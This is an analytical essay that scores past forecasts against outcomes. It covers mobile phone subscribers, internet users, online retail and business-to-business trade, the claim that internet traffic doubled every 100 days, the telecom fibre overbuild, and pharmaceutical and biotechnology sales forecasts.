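Mobile phones were very expensive when the early forecasts were made. A handset cost about $3,000 in 1983, and service cost more than $100 a month. The 1984 article that predicted nearly a million subscribers by 1990 assumed that prices would not fall, although it described that assumption as unlikely. By the mid-1990s the cheapest portable phones cost less than $100, and operators gave many away to attract subscribers.

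Lower prices brought in different customers. The first were mostly car drivers and travelling professionals, but by 1996 Kelly found it common to see teenagers and grandmothers with mobile phones, especially in Hong Kong. Business users bought 71% of the cellular phones sold in the United States in 1988, but by 1994 slightly more American customers had phones for personal use than for business. A forecaster who correctly calculated how many executives with cars would pay $100 a month might still have missed most of the market.

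Falling prices also meant that revenue grew more slowly than the number of users. The average monthly bill fell from $197 in 1985 to about $70 in the mid-1990s. The 1984 article cites estimates that cellular would be a $12 billion industry within ten years, including $4 billion from calls. The Christian Science Monitor's *McCaw Cellular Is the Prize AT&T Has Been Striving For* reports that American operators took in $11 billion from 16 million customers in 1993. If most of that was for calls, the forecast of call revenue was too low by a factor of nearly three, a far smaller error than those in the early subscriber forecasts.

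Kelly also points to a statistical trap for forecasters. Sales of new products usually follow an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Mobile phone sales seemed to be levelling off around 1992, when growth slowed, but growth picked up again in early 1993. Growth in the United States fell to 32% in 1992 and rose to 46% in 1993. Forecasters working in 1991 and 1992 could easily have mistaken a pause for the start of the levelling off, because early growth figures do not determine a market's eventual size. Kelly says this second surge left many forecasts "hopelessly out of date" after only two years.

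The surge had different causes in different countries. New Zealand switched to digital networks, and Hong Kong eased a shortage of radio capacity that had held back sales. The Philippines licensed new operators, which cut prices, and its subscribers more than doubled in 1995, from 202,000 to 484,000. Japan opened handset sales to competition in 1994, and new operators entered the market. The number of subscribers then rose 87% in a year, to 8.05 million.

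Kelly thinks competition was the most important of these causes, and he shows that markets with several operators grew faster. But new competitors, lower prices and digital networks often arrived together, so his evidence does not quite establish that competition mattered most. It does show why extrapolating sales worked badly. Governments decided how many operators to license and how much radio spectrum to release, and forecasters could not predict those decisions from sales figures.

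Forecasters also had little reason to worry about being too low. Low forecasts left operators short of network capacity and handsets, but the operators still beat their business plans easily and made large profits. A client whose sales are twice the forecast is less likely to complain than one who has built a network for customers who never sign up.

### New services that disappointed

Although earlier mobile forecasts had often been too low, forecasters expected too much, too soon, from sending data over mobile networks. In the early 1990s the consultancy Booz Allen & Hamilton estimated that the United States might have 13 million cellular data subscribers by 2000, as Motorola noted in Pen Based Computing's *Motorola Unveils New Wireless Cellular Data Strategy, Opens Proprietary Protocols*. In 1994 the writer Bill Eager thought American revenue from wireless data could approach $10 billion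 a year by 2000, according to a collection of predictions at Elon University. That would have been more than a quarter of the American cellular industry's total revenue around 1999, which was about $37 billion.

At the start of 2001, the industry was still waiting for the "hockey stick", a sudden rise in data use, according to *#TBT*, RCR Wireless' look back at that year's news. Mullins would not have counted either forecast, because both used "may" or "could", but companies made plans based on expectations like these. Smartphones eventually made mobile data an enormous business, but only after 2000, the year the forecasts covered.

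Third-generation (3G) networks, designed to carry video and fast internet access, were meant to supply that growth. AT&T Wireless, by then a separate company, urgently needed revenue from new services because price wars had halved subscription rates between 1999 and 2002. In December 2002 it put off its 3G launch by six months, to the end of 2004, and cut the number of launch cities from 13 to four, according to Covell.

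Satellite phones did worse. In 1996 Kelly called the likely success of satellite services and small-cell digital networks "the big unknown", and named four planned satellite systems, including Iridium. Iridium went bankrupt in 1999, less than a year after it launched. Kelly had warned forecasters that the best standard on paper might not be the cheapest or the first on sale, and urged them to look at what customers wanted. Satellite phones worked even in the middle of an ocean, but most people made their calls where ordinary networks were expanding quickly. Forecasters who underestimated cellular would have tended to overestimate satellites.

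### Errors about who would win

Forecasters misjudged which companies would sell phones as well as how many people would buy them. Gartner's 2011 forecast was roughly right about smartphone sales but badly wrong about Windows Phone. IDC also expected Windows Phone to overtake Apple's iPhone system, with a share of more than 20% in 2015. Tech Monitor, which gives the target date as 2016, reports that Windows Phone's share was below 1% at the end of that year. The outcome ratio, measured against IDC's forecast for 2015, is less than 0.05.

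The agreement between the two firms added little evidence for their forecasts, though it would have reassured a client. Both firms knew that Nokia was moving to Microsoft's software, and they probably based their forecasts on that.

Phone makers misjudged the competition even though they had their own sales figures. Evans, in *Mobile, smartphones and hindsight*, recalls that senior managers at Nokia and at RIM, which made the BlackBerry, laughed at the iPhone. They noticed what the first model lacked, and their own advanced phones seemed to be selling well. Rising sales misled them, as slowing growth had misled the subscriber forecasters of 1992, because in both cases recent figures described current customers in a market that was about to change.

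Operators had trouble turning correct forecasts of demand into profit. According to The Independent, most telecommunications companies were in financial trouble after the internet and mobile boom, even though demand was still growing fast. They had expanded too much and had debts to repay while call prices were falling. Price cuts had attracted more subscribers than many forecasters predicted, but had also made each subscriber worth less to the operators.

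## Forecasts of the internet and online commerce

In the mid-1990s most forecasters underestimated how many people would use the internet, much as they had underestimated mobile phones. By 1999 some of the same firms were greatly overestimating how much people and companies would buy online. The most expensive error was misjudging how fast internet traffic was already growing. Telecommunications companies built fibre networks believing that traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year.

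### Forecasts made before the boom

The web's basic protocol dates from 1991, and the web took off around 1993. That year Meta Group held a conference for technology managers, and its agenda summary covered global networking strategies without mentioning the web, according to Computerworld.

Most 1995 forecasts of the number of internet users were too low. Forrester expected 34.9 million users worldwide by 1998. The actual number was more than 100 million, at least 2.9 times the forecast, according to a 1999 article by the writer Evan Schwartz in Elon University's collection of predictions. Schwartz thought such low forecasts did harm because they let companies believe they could put off planning for the internet.

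Forrester may even have been wrong about the number of users in the year it made the forecast. Mary Meeker, an analyst at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, later estimated that there were 35 million users in 1995, according to Fox News' *Internet then and now a lot has changed*. But there was no agreed way to count users. A paper written for the US Defense Department around the time of Forrester's forecast put the number of people with access at 20 million and cited projections of 100 million by 2000, according to Elon University.

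Meeker's *Internet Report*, first published in 1995, became the best-known investment guide to the internet. According to Tech Monitor, her later report on internet advertising forecast about 152 million users by 2000. She was probably counting the whole world, since 152 million would have been more than half of all Americans. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) gives about 150 million users for the United States alone at the end of 2000. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, elsewhere used 500 million as a generous figure for the world. Meeker's outcome ratio, the actual number of users divided by her forecast, is therefore between about 1 and 3.3.

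Meeker's advertising forecast also depended heavily on her guess that advertisers would spend $25 to $50 a year per user. With 152 million users, that gave a market of $3.8 billion to $7.6 billion. Advertisers were then spending about $9 per user, which would have produced $1.4 billion.

A few people overestimated the internet's growth. In 1995 the internet publisher Alan Meckler agreed with predictions of 700 million or more users by 2000, according to Elon University. Even on Odlyzko's generous figure, that was at least 40% too high.

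### Gartner on Java

In the mid-1990s, Gartner predicted that Java, a programming language, would be the standard way to put working programs into web pages by early 1998, and that 30% of websites would contain such programs by 1999. John Wood, a former president of the Australian Java user group, told Computerworld that neither forecast had come true. Java ran too slowly in browsers, and most websites still only displayed information.

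Programs did eventually become common on web pages, but most were written in JavaScript, which is a different language from Java despite its name. Gartner was too early about the general trend and wrong about the product, so a company that trained its web designers in Java could not have recovered its investment by waiting.

Gartner did better when it was sceptical. In 1996 it expected the network computer, a cheap office machine that relied on a central server, to appeal to only a small fraction of office workers. Shipments in 1998 came to about 450,000, well below what others had expected. Gartner was right partly because PC makers responded to the threat with much cheaper machines.

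### Online shopping

The US Census Bureau's surveys provide an independent count of online sales. The bureau's *E-commerce 2000* reports that American retailers sold $15 billion of goods online in 1999 and $29 billion in 2000. *E-commerce 2003 Highlights* reports sales of $45 billion in 2002 and $56 billion in 2003, and *E-commerce 2004* reports $71 billion in 2004 and about $88 billion in 2005.

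Some forecasts were still too low as late as 1998. That November, the research firm eMarketer predicted that worldwide online shopping would reach $35.3 billion in 2002 (Cox, 1998, *Report Forecasts 784% Increase in Online Shopping Revenues*). American retailers alone sold more than that online that year. The firm's forecast for 1999 was worse, at $7.7 billion worldwide, about half of what Americans spent.

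Forrester made a much bolder forecast in 1998, expecting Americans to spend $108 billion online in 2003, according to InternetNews' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003*. The Census Bureau's figure for that year was $56 billion, which gives an outcome ratio of 0.52. But Forrester included travel and left out cars, while the Census retail figure includes cars and leaves out most travel. Forrester later counted $95.7 billion for 2003, which gives a ratio of 0.89 if the firm kept the same definition.

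The Census Bureau made a rough estimate of all consumer e-commerce in 2003 by adding the online revenue of service industries to that of retailers. The total, $106 billion, was almost exactly what Forrester had forecast, but the match is largely a coincidence because the service industries include computer systems design, which mostly serves businesses. Forrester's own count is probably the fairest of the three, though it comes from the company that made the forecast.

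Forecasts rose as the boom went on. Forrester later expected online retail sales of $144 billion in 2003. Dataquest, a research firm owned by Gartner, forecast $147 billion for the same year, according to ClickZ's *Business-to-Consumer E-Commerce*. In 1999 Forrester forecast $184 billion for 2004 in *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004*. All three forecasts have outcome ratios just under 0.4 on the Census figures. On Forrester's own count of sales, the ratios for the two 2003 forecasts rise to about 0.65. Forrester's forecasts had become less accurate with new data because that data came from a boom.

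Dataquest expected American online sales to grow by 64% a year from 1999 to 2003, but they grew by 39% a year according to Census figures. Unlike the mobile phone forecasters of 1995, Dataquest was right to expect a slowdown. Online retail sales nearly doubled in 2000, and three more years at that rate would have brought them to $205 billion in 2003. That naive benchmark would have been far less accurate than Dataquest's forecast.

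After the crash, Forrester became more cautious and expected online sales to grow 19% a year from 2003 to 2008. According to Census figures, they grew by about 25% in each of the first two years.

### Trade between businesses

Forecasts of business-to-business trade were far larger. In December 1998 Forrester expected American companies' trade over the internet to grow from $43 billion that year to $1.3 trillion in 2003, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Forrester* (1998). The Census Bureau put electronic trade between businesses at $1.57 trillion in 2003. A careless comparison of the two 2003 figures makes the forecast look excellent and only slightly too low.

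But most of the Census total had little to do with the web. It included electronic data interchange (EDI), in which companies' computers exchange orders in a standard format, usually over private networks. Carmakers and their suppliers had used it for years. In 2003 EDI accounted for 86% of electronic sales by independent wholesalers. The best evidence for manufacturers is from mid-2000, when plants that mainly used EDI accounted for two-thirds of electronic shipments and plants that mainly used the internet for only 5%, according to the Census Bureau.

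These shares allow a rough estimate of internet trade alone. If the internet accounted for 14% of all wholesalers' electronic sales and between 5% and a third of manufacturers', internet trade in 2003 was between about $140 billion and $380 billion, and Forrester's outcome ratio was between 0.1 and 0.3. The true figure may have been somewhat higher, since the surveys left out about a quarter of the economy and some EDI orders went over the internet. But EDI's share of wholesalers' electronic sales fell only from 88% in 2000 to 85% in 2004, so companies were switching much more slowly than Forrester expected.

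Forrester had already published and withdrawn a better forecast. In mid-1997 it predicted $327 billion of internet trade between businesses in 2002, but it dropped that forecast because growth had "outstripped that projection", according to Protein's *Icommerce Cruises*. The same estimation method gives between $130 billion and $350 billion for 2002, so the forecast may have been close to right.

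Forrester raised its forecast for 2003 to $1.8 trillion and then forecast $2.7 trillion for 2004, in *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004*. The actual total for 2004 was only $1.82 trillion, even with EDI included. More than 90% of the firms in Forrester's report had described plans to buy and sell online. They may well have done so, but such plans are weak evidence of how much a company will buy.

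Forrester also expected new online marketplaces, such as auctions and exchanges, to handle 53% of this trade, or $1.4 trillion. According to the Census Bureau, agents, brokers and electronic marketplaces together made only about 10% of all wholesale sales, online and offline, in 2002. If that share held in 2004, they sold about $530 billion of goods that year. Some exchanges may have fallen outside this category, but the gap is so large that Forrester was almost certainly wrong about how companies would trade as well as how much.

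The Boston Consulting Group's forecast is easier to score because it included EDI. The group expected electronic trade between American businesses to grow by 33% a year, from $671 billion in 1998 to $2.8 trillion in 2003, according to InternetNews' *Higher Growth Rates Predicted for B2B E-Commerce*. The outcome ratio is 0.56. The group also expected the internet to supply 90% of the increase, according to InternetNews' *Online B-to-B Market Growing at 33 Percent a Year*, but EDI was still supplying most of the growth in 2004.

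Forecasters disagreed even about the current size of business-to-business online trade. For 1998, eMarketer estimated it at $15.9 billion, and the research firm Simba at $19 billion, according to Nicholls (1998), in *E-Commerce to Reach $28 Billion This Year*. Forrester estimated $43 billion, and the Boston Consulting Group $92 billion for the internet alone. Worldwide forecasts came to range from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Finally, a Conservative Forecast*. Some of this spread came from differing definitions, so a client who averaged the figures would have been combining measures of different things.

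### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported an estimate by UUNet, one of the largest internet carriers, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The department's source was a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, according to *Growth in the "New Economy"*, a study of American network use. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, later wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999.

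The claim may have started as a statement about network capacity rather than traffic on the whole internet. In a message to a mailing list of network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) wrote that UUNet's executives were mostly talking about the capacity of their own network. The claim had also once been roughly true of internet traffic, which grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996 as the web spread.

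Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman had noticed by early 1998 that the spurt was over. By their estimates, American internet backbones, the main long-distance links, carried about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996, between 2,500 and 4,000 a year later, and between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000. Traffic therefore grew by roughly 90% to 120% a year. Carriers kept their figures private after 1995, so the estimates are rough, but other evidence supports them. The measurement group CAIDA thought traffic had doubled every 12 to 18 months in the late 1990s. On the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, traffic grew by a steady 88% a year for almost five years.

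Simple arithmetic also showed that the claim could not have been true for long. American backbone traffic was about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Had it doubled every three months, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. To produce that much traffic, each of the country's 150 million users would have had to receive five million bits a second, day and night. Odlyzko points out in *Internet growth* that most of them had modems that could handle 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

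The claim that UUNet's capacity was growing eightfold each year was no more plausible. The company said in 2001 that it had enough high-speed line to circle the earth ten times. Odlyzko writes in *Internet growth myths* that, at that growth rate, it would have had an eighth of a mile of such line at the end of 1994.

Several consultancies did get the growth rate about right. Probe Research and Ovum put it closer to a doubling each year, as did a joint study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey that drew partly on Coffman and Odlyzko's work. Buyers of commercial research could have found these estimates, but they were less exciting than the wrong figure and fewer people repeated them.

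Many engineers at large carriers also knew that internet traffic was growing more slowly than claimed. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the mailing list what they had believed at the time, and reported the replies in *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Genuity, a carrier, had kept quiet because customers might have concluded that it was growing slowly and losing market share. Other engineers did not want to embarrass colleagues in front of outsiders, or found the claim useful when asking their managers for money. AT&T's internet division told its customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold each year, although AT&T's researchers had publicly said twofold. The division's own traffic was growing fourfold, so it believed it was losing market share when it was rapidly gaining it.

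Forecasters of modem growth around 1970 had avoided this mistake. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970, a rate that would have led to 200 billion modems by 2000. The forecasters expected growth of 25% to 30% a year, and Coffman and Odlyzko found that growth in the 1970s roughly followed those projections.

### The fibre networks

Investors took the claim to mean that network capacity would be scarce. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of American fibre could not meet demand over the next few years. Odlyzko thinks such statements helped inflate the share prices of companies that made optical equipment.

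From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew about fivefold. Over the same period, new equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew only fourfold, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*.

Demand grew so little because the internet was still a small part of the network. At the end of 1997 it used about 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was doubling each year. Private company lines used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. At those rates, total bandwidth use would quadruple in four years. Builders who applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network made a second large error.

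*The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023) reports that Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, planned for demand to double each year. This forecast was correct, but the company still failed. It had assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits they needed. They did not, and competitors who wrongly expected far faster growth flooded its market.

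Odlyzko's impression, for which he admits he lacks hard data, is that much of the fibre never carried any traffic because better fibre came along. Some of the empty pipes laid beside it were useful later, because companies could blow the new fibre through them.

### Whether the forecasts were merely early

The table shows when each forecast level was reached, to test the common claim that internet forecasters of the 1990s were right about what would happen but wrong about when. Census Bureau figures are for retail sales unless otherwise noted in the row. Dates after 2005 are estimates, mostly calculated by assuming steady growth between the Census figures for 2005 and those for 2018 in the Census Bureau's *Manufacturing, Not Online Shopping, Ranks No. 1 in E-Commerce* (2021).

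| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Outcome ratio | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.9 million users worldwide in 1998 (Forrester) | 1995 | Over 100 million | Over 2.9 | About 1995 |
| 152 million users in 2000 (Morgan Stanley) | Mid-1990s | 150 to 500 million | 1.0 to 3.3 | By about 2000 |
| $35.3 billion of online shopping worldwide in 2002 (eMarketer) | 1998 | Over $45 billion | Over 1.3 | By 2002 |
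| $108 billion of US shopping and travel in 2003 (Forrester) | 1998 | $56 billion (Census Bureau); $95.7 billion (Forrester) | 0.52; 0.89 | 2006 or 2007; about 2004 |
| $147 billion of US consumer sales in 2003 (Dataquest) | 1999 | $56 billion | 0.38 | About 2009 |
| $184 billion of US online retail in 2004 (Forrester) | 1999 | $71 billion | 0.39 | About 2011 |
| $327 billion of US business trade online in 2002 (Forrester) | 1997 | About $130 to $350 billion | 0.4 to 1.1 | Unclear |
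| $1.3 trillion of US business trade online in 2003 (Forrester) | 1998 | About $140 to $380 billion | 0.1 to 0.3 | After 2004 |
| $2.8 trillion of US business trade in 2003, including EDI (Boston Consulting Group) | About 1999 | $1.57 trillion | 0.56 | Late 2000s |
| US traffic doubling every 100 days, applied to 1998–2000 | 1997 | Growth of about 8-fold, not 2,000-fold | 0.004 | 2008 or later |

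The saying fits online shopping best. American retailers sold $519.6 billion online in 2018, far more than anyone in the table forecast for the early 2000s. But the forecasts looked only four or five years ahead, and Census figures show that sales reached the predicted levels about three to seven years late. All of the forecasts fail Mullins's 30% rule on those figures. Forrester's 1998 forecast is the only one that passes when measured against the firm's own count.

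The saying is backwards for user numbers, which grew sooner than forecast. It is half true for trade between businesses. Electronic orders made up two-thirds of American manufacturers' shipments by 2018, but the companies that bet on online marketplaces in 2000 had chosen the wrong way to move that trade online.

The traffic claim shows how little the saying can mean. If traffic had kept doubling each year, it would have reached the level implied for the end of 2000 about eight years late. Growth eventually slowed, and at the exchange points where networks meet it was only 23% in 2023 and 17% in 2024, according to *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025). Traffic was still bound to reach that level at some point, because a market that keeps growing will eventually reach almost any level. Inflation makes forecasts in dollars even more likely to come true eventually. A forecast therefore deserves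 credit for predicting a level only if the market might plausibly never have reached it.

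## Forecasts of biotechnology and drug sales

Sales forecasts for new drugs are some of the best evidence on how accurate commercial forecasts are. Stock analysts forecast the sales of many new drugs, and companies later report the actual sales, so researchers can score whole sets of forecasts instead of the few that people remember. Forecasts about biotechnology as a whole, meaning the use of living cells and genetic information to develop drugs and other products, are much harder to check. Analysts' forecasts for single drugs were usually wrong, but they were too low about as often as too high. Investors and consultants expected far too much of the field, at least until the mid-2000s.

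### Sales of single drugs

The best-known study is *Pharmaceutical Forecasting: Throwing Darts?* (2013), by Myoung Cha, Bassel Rifai and Pasha Sarraf of McKinsey. According to Fierce Pharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts*, they compared about 1,700 consensus estimates for 260 drugs launched from 2002 to 2011 with each drug's actual peak annual sales. More than 60% of the forecasts were over 40% too high or too low, so most ratios of actual to forecast sales were below 0.71 or above 1.67.

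Accuracy improved slowly. Forecasts made a year before launch were off by 71%, and those made at launch by 58%. Even six years after launch, with a long sales history to work from, analysts missed the eventual peak by 45%. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Spread the wings of uncertainty*, Cha and colleagues blame much of the error on unforeseen events, such as a new competitor, bad clinical data or stricter regulation. StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2013) notes that analysts also did no better on later drugs in a class than on the first, although the first should have given them some idea of the market.

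Some forecasts were too high and others too low. The median forecast was within 4% of actual sales, but a significant number were more than 160% too high, meaning those drugs earned less than two-fifths of what analysts expected. According to Business Insider, Morgan Stanley restated this finding in a note as a claim that estimates are "in general >160% of peak sales". An investor who believed the note and cut every forecast by more than a third would have made the typical forecast much too low.

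Analysts tended to underestimate sales of cancer drugs, perhaps because regulators later approved them for more uses, and to overestimate sales of drugs for the heart and nervous system. Before launch, they also tended to underestimate sales of large companies' drugs and overestimate those of small companies' drugs.

A reader of the forum post objected that the study covers only analysts at banks and brokers, who have a reputation for bias, and asked to see drug companies' internal forecasts. *Assessing the Accuracy of Sales Forecasts Submitted by Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kossmeier, Themanns and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to providing them. A company that wants Austria's public health insurers to pay for a drug must forecast how many packs it will sell in the first three years. The paper compares these forecasts for 102 drugs, submitted from 2005 to 2014, with the number of packs the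 insurers paid for. Counting packs rather than money removes price changes as a source of error.

The companies' forecasts were often badly wrong too. The median drug sold 75% of the forecast amount, so the typical forecast was a third too high. About 37% of the drugs sold less than half the forecast amount, and 19% sold more than twice as much. Forecasts did not improve over the ten years.

The median overestimate grew from 18% in the first year to 34% in the third. If sales had merely been late, they would probably have begun to catch up with the forecasts. In Wales, according to a study that Kossmeier and colleagues cite, the average shortfall grew from 41% in the first year to 62% in the third.

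The median Austrian forecast was 84% too high for the more innovative drugs but only 4% too high for new members of existing drug classes. The paper's abstract reverses this comparison. Forecasts for drugs in existing classes were still off by more than a factor of two in 53% of cases, compared with 60% for the innovative drugs. Familiarity seems to have removed most of the bias but little of the uncertainty, which fits what Cha and colleagues found for later drugs in a class.

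These may not be the forecasts that companies use internally. A low forecast makes a drug look affordable to an insurer, but a listed company can't easily give insurers a lower figure than it gives its shareholders. Public bodies with nothing to sell also made large errors. A Dutch institute expected new hepatitis C drugs to cost between €388 million and €510 million, but they cost €248 million. *Forecasting drug utilization and expenditure* found that year-ahead forecasts of changes in spending on individual drug groups in Stockholm explained only 5% of the variation in the actual changes.

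### A few drugs earn most of the money

McKinsey's *The secret of successful drug launches* (2014) and studies by Deloitte and L.E.K. Consulting also compared consensus estimates with later sales. They found more drugs that sold less than estimated than Cha and colleagues did.

| Study | Drugs | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | 260, launched 2002–2011 | Peak sales, by analysts | Over 60% off by more than 40%; median within 4% |
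| McKinsey | 210, launched 2003–2009 | First-year sales, by analysts a year before launch | Two-thirds sold 80% of the forecast or less; 13% sold more than double |
| Deloitte | 149, launched in the US 2012–2017 | First-year sales, by analysts at approval | 36% fell at least 20% short; 26% far exceeded the forecast |
| L.E.K. Consulting | Over 450, launched in the US since 2004 | Sales, by analysts before launch | About half fell more than 20% short |
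| Kossmeier and colleagues | 102, Austria, 2005–2014 | Packs sold in three years, by the companies | 37% sold less than half the forecast; 19% more than double |

The results differ partly because McKinsey and Deloitte looked at first-year sales, and a drug can start slowly and still reach its predicted peak. Deloitte may have found fewer misses than McKinsey because the forecasts it studied dated from the drug's approval, when analysts knew more.

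Drug revenues are also very unequal. In L.E.K.'s sample, the average drug reached peak American sales of about $800 million a year, but over half never reached $250 million. If an analyst had forecast $800 million for every drug, the total would have been right, but over half the forecasts would have been more than three times the drug's actual peak sales. According to figures in *Pharma 2005*, a 1998 report by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, new drugs earned an average of $265 million a year, but about 90% of them earned less than $180 million. The other 10% must have averaged more than $1 billion a year.

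A forecast can be a sound average of the possible outcomes and still be too high most of the time. Suppose a drug has one chance in five of earning $2 billion a year and four chances in five of earning $100 million. The average is $480 million, which the drug would not earn in either case. That average would help an investor who owns shares in fifty drug companies, but it would be of little use to a manager deciding how large a factory to build.

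The unequal distribution of sales across drugs doesn't explain every forecasting error. A study by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) found essentially no correlation between the peak sales predicted at a drug's approval and its actual peak, according to Timmerman Report. If that is right, analysts could not tell which drugs would sell better than others, and forecasting the average for every drug would have been at least as accurate. Early sales are a better guide. L.E.K. found that drugs reach about half their peak sales by the third year on average, so doubling third-year sales would be a naive benchmark for analysts' forecasts, which were still 45% off after six years.

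Analysts' forecasts have also been far too low. In McKinsey's sample, 13% of drugs sold more than twice the forecast amount in their first year, and one drug in Austria sold nearly seven times its forecast. EP Vantage's *Blockbuster Expectations Don't Always Translate to Market Reality* (2013) describes a five-year review of expected blockbusters and near-blockbusters, in which the drugs with the highest expectations often fell short while others far exceeded low expectations.

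These underestimates can cost more than overestimates. If analysts forecast sales of $500 million, actual sales six times higher would exceed the forecast by $2.5 billion, while sales six times lower would fall short by only about $420 million. An investor who passed over every drug with a modest forecast would have avoided many failures, but might also have missed one of the few drugs that pay for the rest.

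### Forecasts from the genome boom

Around 2000, as scientists were finishing the first draft of the human genome, consultancies and banks forecast what it would do for drug research. In June 2001, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated that developing a new drug cost $880 million, including failures. Companies that used genomics well could save up to $300 million and two years per drug, according to *Boston Consulting Group Quantifies Benefits of Genomic Technologies for Streamlined Drug Discovery* (2001). In July, BCG put the best-case saving from genetics at more than $500 million, according to *Potential for Huge Rewards but High Risks Identified in report on Genetics* (2001). These forecasts gave drug companies a reason to buy the technology, though neither had a target date.

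The cost of developing a new drug rose instead. *Development costs for a new pharmaceutical*, a chart by the German drug industry association vfa, lists published estimates of $802 million in 2001 and between $970 million and $1.6 billion in 2005. The 2005 estimates were 1.7 to 2.8 times the cost of about $580 million implied by BCG's first forecast.

That comparison is a little unfair, because a drug takes about ten years to develop and few of those approved by 2005 could have been developed with the new tools from the start. But about a decade after BCG made its forecasts, its *Can R&D Be Fixed?* reported that technologies such as genomics had made individual steps of research more productive while total output had "consistently declined". A likely reason is that failures accounted for 75% of the cost of a new drug, by BCG's own 2001 estimate, so choosing better candidates mattered more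 than speeding up each step.

Extrapolating the earlier trend would have produced a much better forecast. The estimates in the vfa chart rose from $231 million in 1991 to $802 million in 2001, or about 13% a year. Four more years at that rate would have given $1.3 billion in 2005, near the middle of the later range. The close match is partly luck, because the estimates come from researchers who used different methods, but the upward trend was already visible in 2001.

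PwC gave sensible warnings about genomics but also made forecasts that were far too optimistic. It said in 1998 that genomics would not solve the drug industry's problems and that research spending would rise relative to sales before any returns arrived. But it also suggested that the genome might provide 25,000 new drug targets, the molecules in the body that drugs act on. PwC was assuming that humans had 80,000 to 100,000 genes. Later counts found only about 20,000 that code for proteins, fewer than the number of new targets it had suggested. PwC also expected companies to move "straight from the test tube to man" within a few years, without testing drugs on animals first. Companies were still routinely doing animal tests in 2005 and long afterwards.

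Forecasts for bioinformatics, the use of software to analyse biological data, came closer. *Biotechnology Industry*, citing the investment bank Oscar Gruss (2000) among others, says that this market might grow from $290 million in 1998 to more than $2 billion by 2005. *Global Bioinformatics Market Possesses Star Attraction*, by the research firm RNCOS, puts the market at $1.4 billion in 2005, which gives an outcome ratio of 0.7. But Drug Discovery News' *Global bioinformatics market forecast to hit $6 billion by 2010* reports that another firm, TriMark, put it at about $3 billion in 2004, which would make the forecast too low.

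Forecasters disagreed even more about the wider market for computing in the life sciences. IBM, which was spending $100 million on a supercomputer aimed at this market, put it at $3.5 billion in 2000 and more than $9 billion by 2003 (HPCwire, 2000). Frost & Sullivan, a research firm, expected only $6.5 billion in 2004 (Moore, *From Dot-Coms to Dot-Genomes*, 2001). IDC put the market at $18 billion in 2001 and forecast $38 billion by 2006, with growth of 24% a year (LabOnline, *Analyst IDC bets on bio-IT boom*, 2002). IDC's figures are inconsistent, since growth from $18 billion to $38 billion in five years is only 16% a year, and growth of 24% a year would have led to $53 billion.

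### The expected revolution in medicine

Long before the genome boom, investors hoped that small biotechnology companies close to basic science would produce many new drugs and vast profits, as Harvard Business School professor Gary Pisano describes in *Can Science Be a Business?* (Harvard Business Review, 2006). The industry attracted more than $300 billion in capital in its first 30 years.

Public biotech companies first made a combined profit in 2002. In 2004 they made about $2.5 billion on sales of just over $35 billion, and without Amgen they would have made a loss, according to Wilan in *The Benefit of Longer-term Biotech Deals*. Sales had grown exponentially, so a revenue forecast could have been right while investors lost money. Investors would have done well if they had picked Amgen early.

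In 2004, two British researchers, Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin, compared biotechnology's promises with the number of new drugs. BioEdge's *Is the biotech revolution a myth?* reported that spending had risen tenfold worldwide while the number of drugs stayed steady. Nightingale and Martin concluded that biotechnology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as earlier technologies had. They extended the argument with Hopkins and two other colleagues in 2007. *The myth of the biotech revolution* found no support for the widespread belief among consultants and academics that biotechnology was having a revolutionary effect on health care or economic development. Because Nightingale and Martin worked on both papers, the second does not independently confirm the first.

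The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending fell from 2.6 in 1998 to 0.3 in 2007, according to Bain & Company. In the strategy+business interview *Gary Pisano*, Pisano said he had found that biotech companies' research was no more productive than that of older drug companies.

A 2007 rebuttal of Pisano in the biotechnology magazine GEN used his own data to show that public biotech companies' inflation-adjusted research spending per new drug had fallen from $2.0 billion in 1985 to $1.2 billion in 2004. The improvement was real, but the 1985 figure was probably high because many companies were young and had not yet finished developing a drug. Investors had hoped for many new drugs at low cost, and $1.2 billion per drug was still far from that.

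Pisano's explanation for the disappointment also suggests why drugs are harder to forecast than computers. A chip designer knows the system that a chip has to fit, but nobody fully understands the human body, which also varies from person to person. Drug development therefore still depends heavily on trial and error. PwC reported that about 30% of compounds failed in the first phase of human trials and 50% in the second. One bad trial can reduce a drug's expected sales to zero, and even a successful drug can take ten years and a billion dollars to reach patients.

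Biotechnology's results improved later. The number of new drugs approved each year was rising again by 2020, according to *The endless frontier?*. Between 2015 and 2021, leading drug companies obtained about two-thirds of their newly approved drugs from outside, mostly from biotech firms. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* argues that new cancer drugs appeared only after research on the underlying technologies had matured, and that this delay was predictable.

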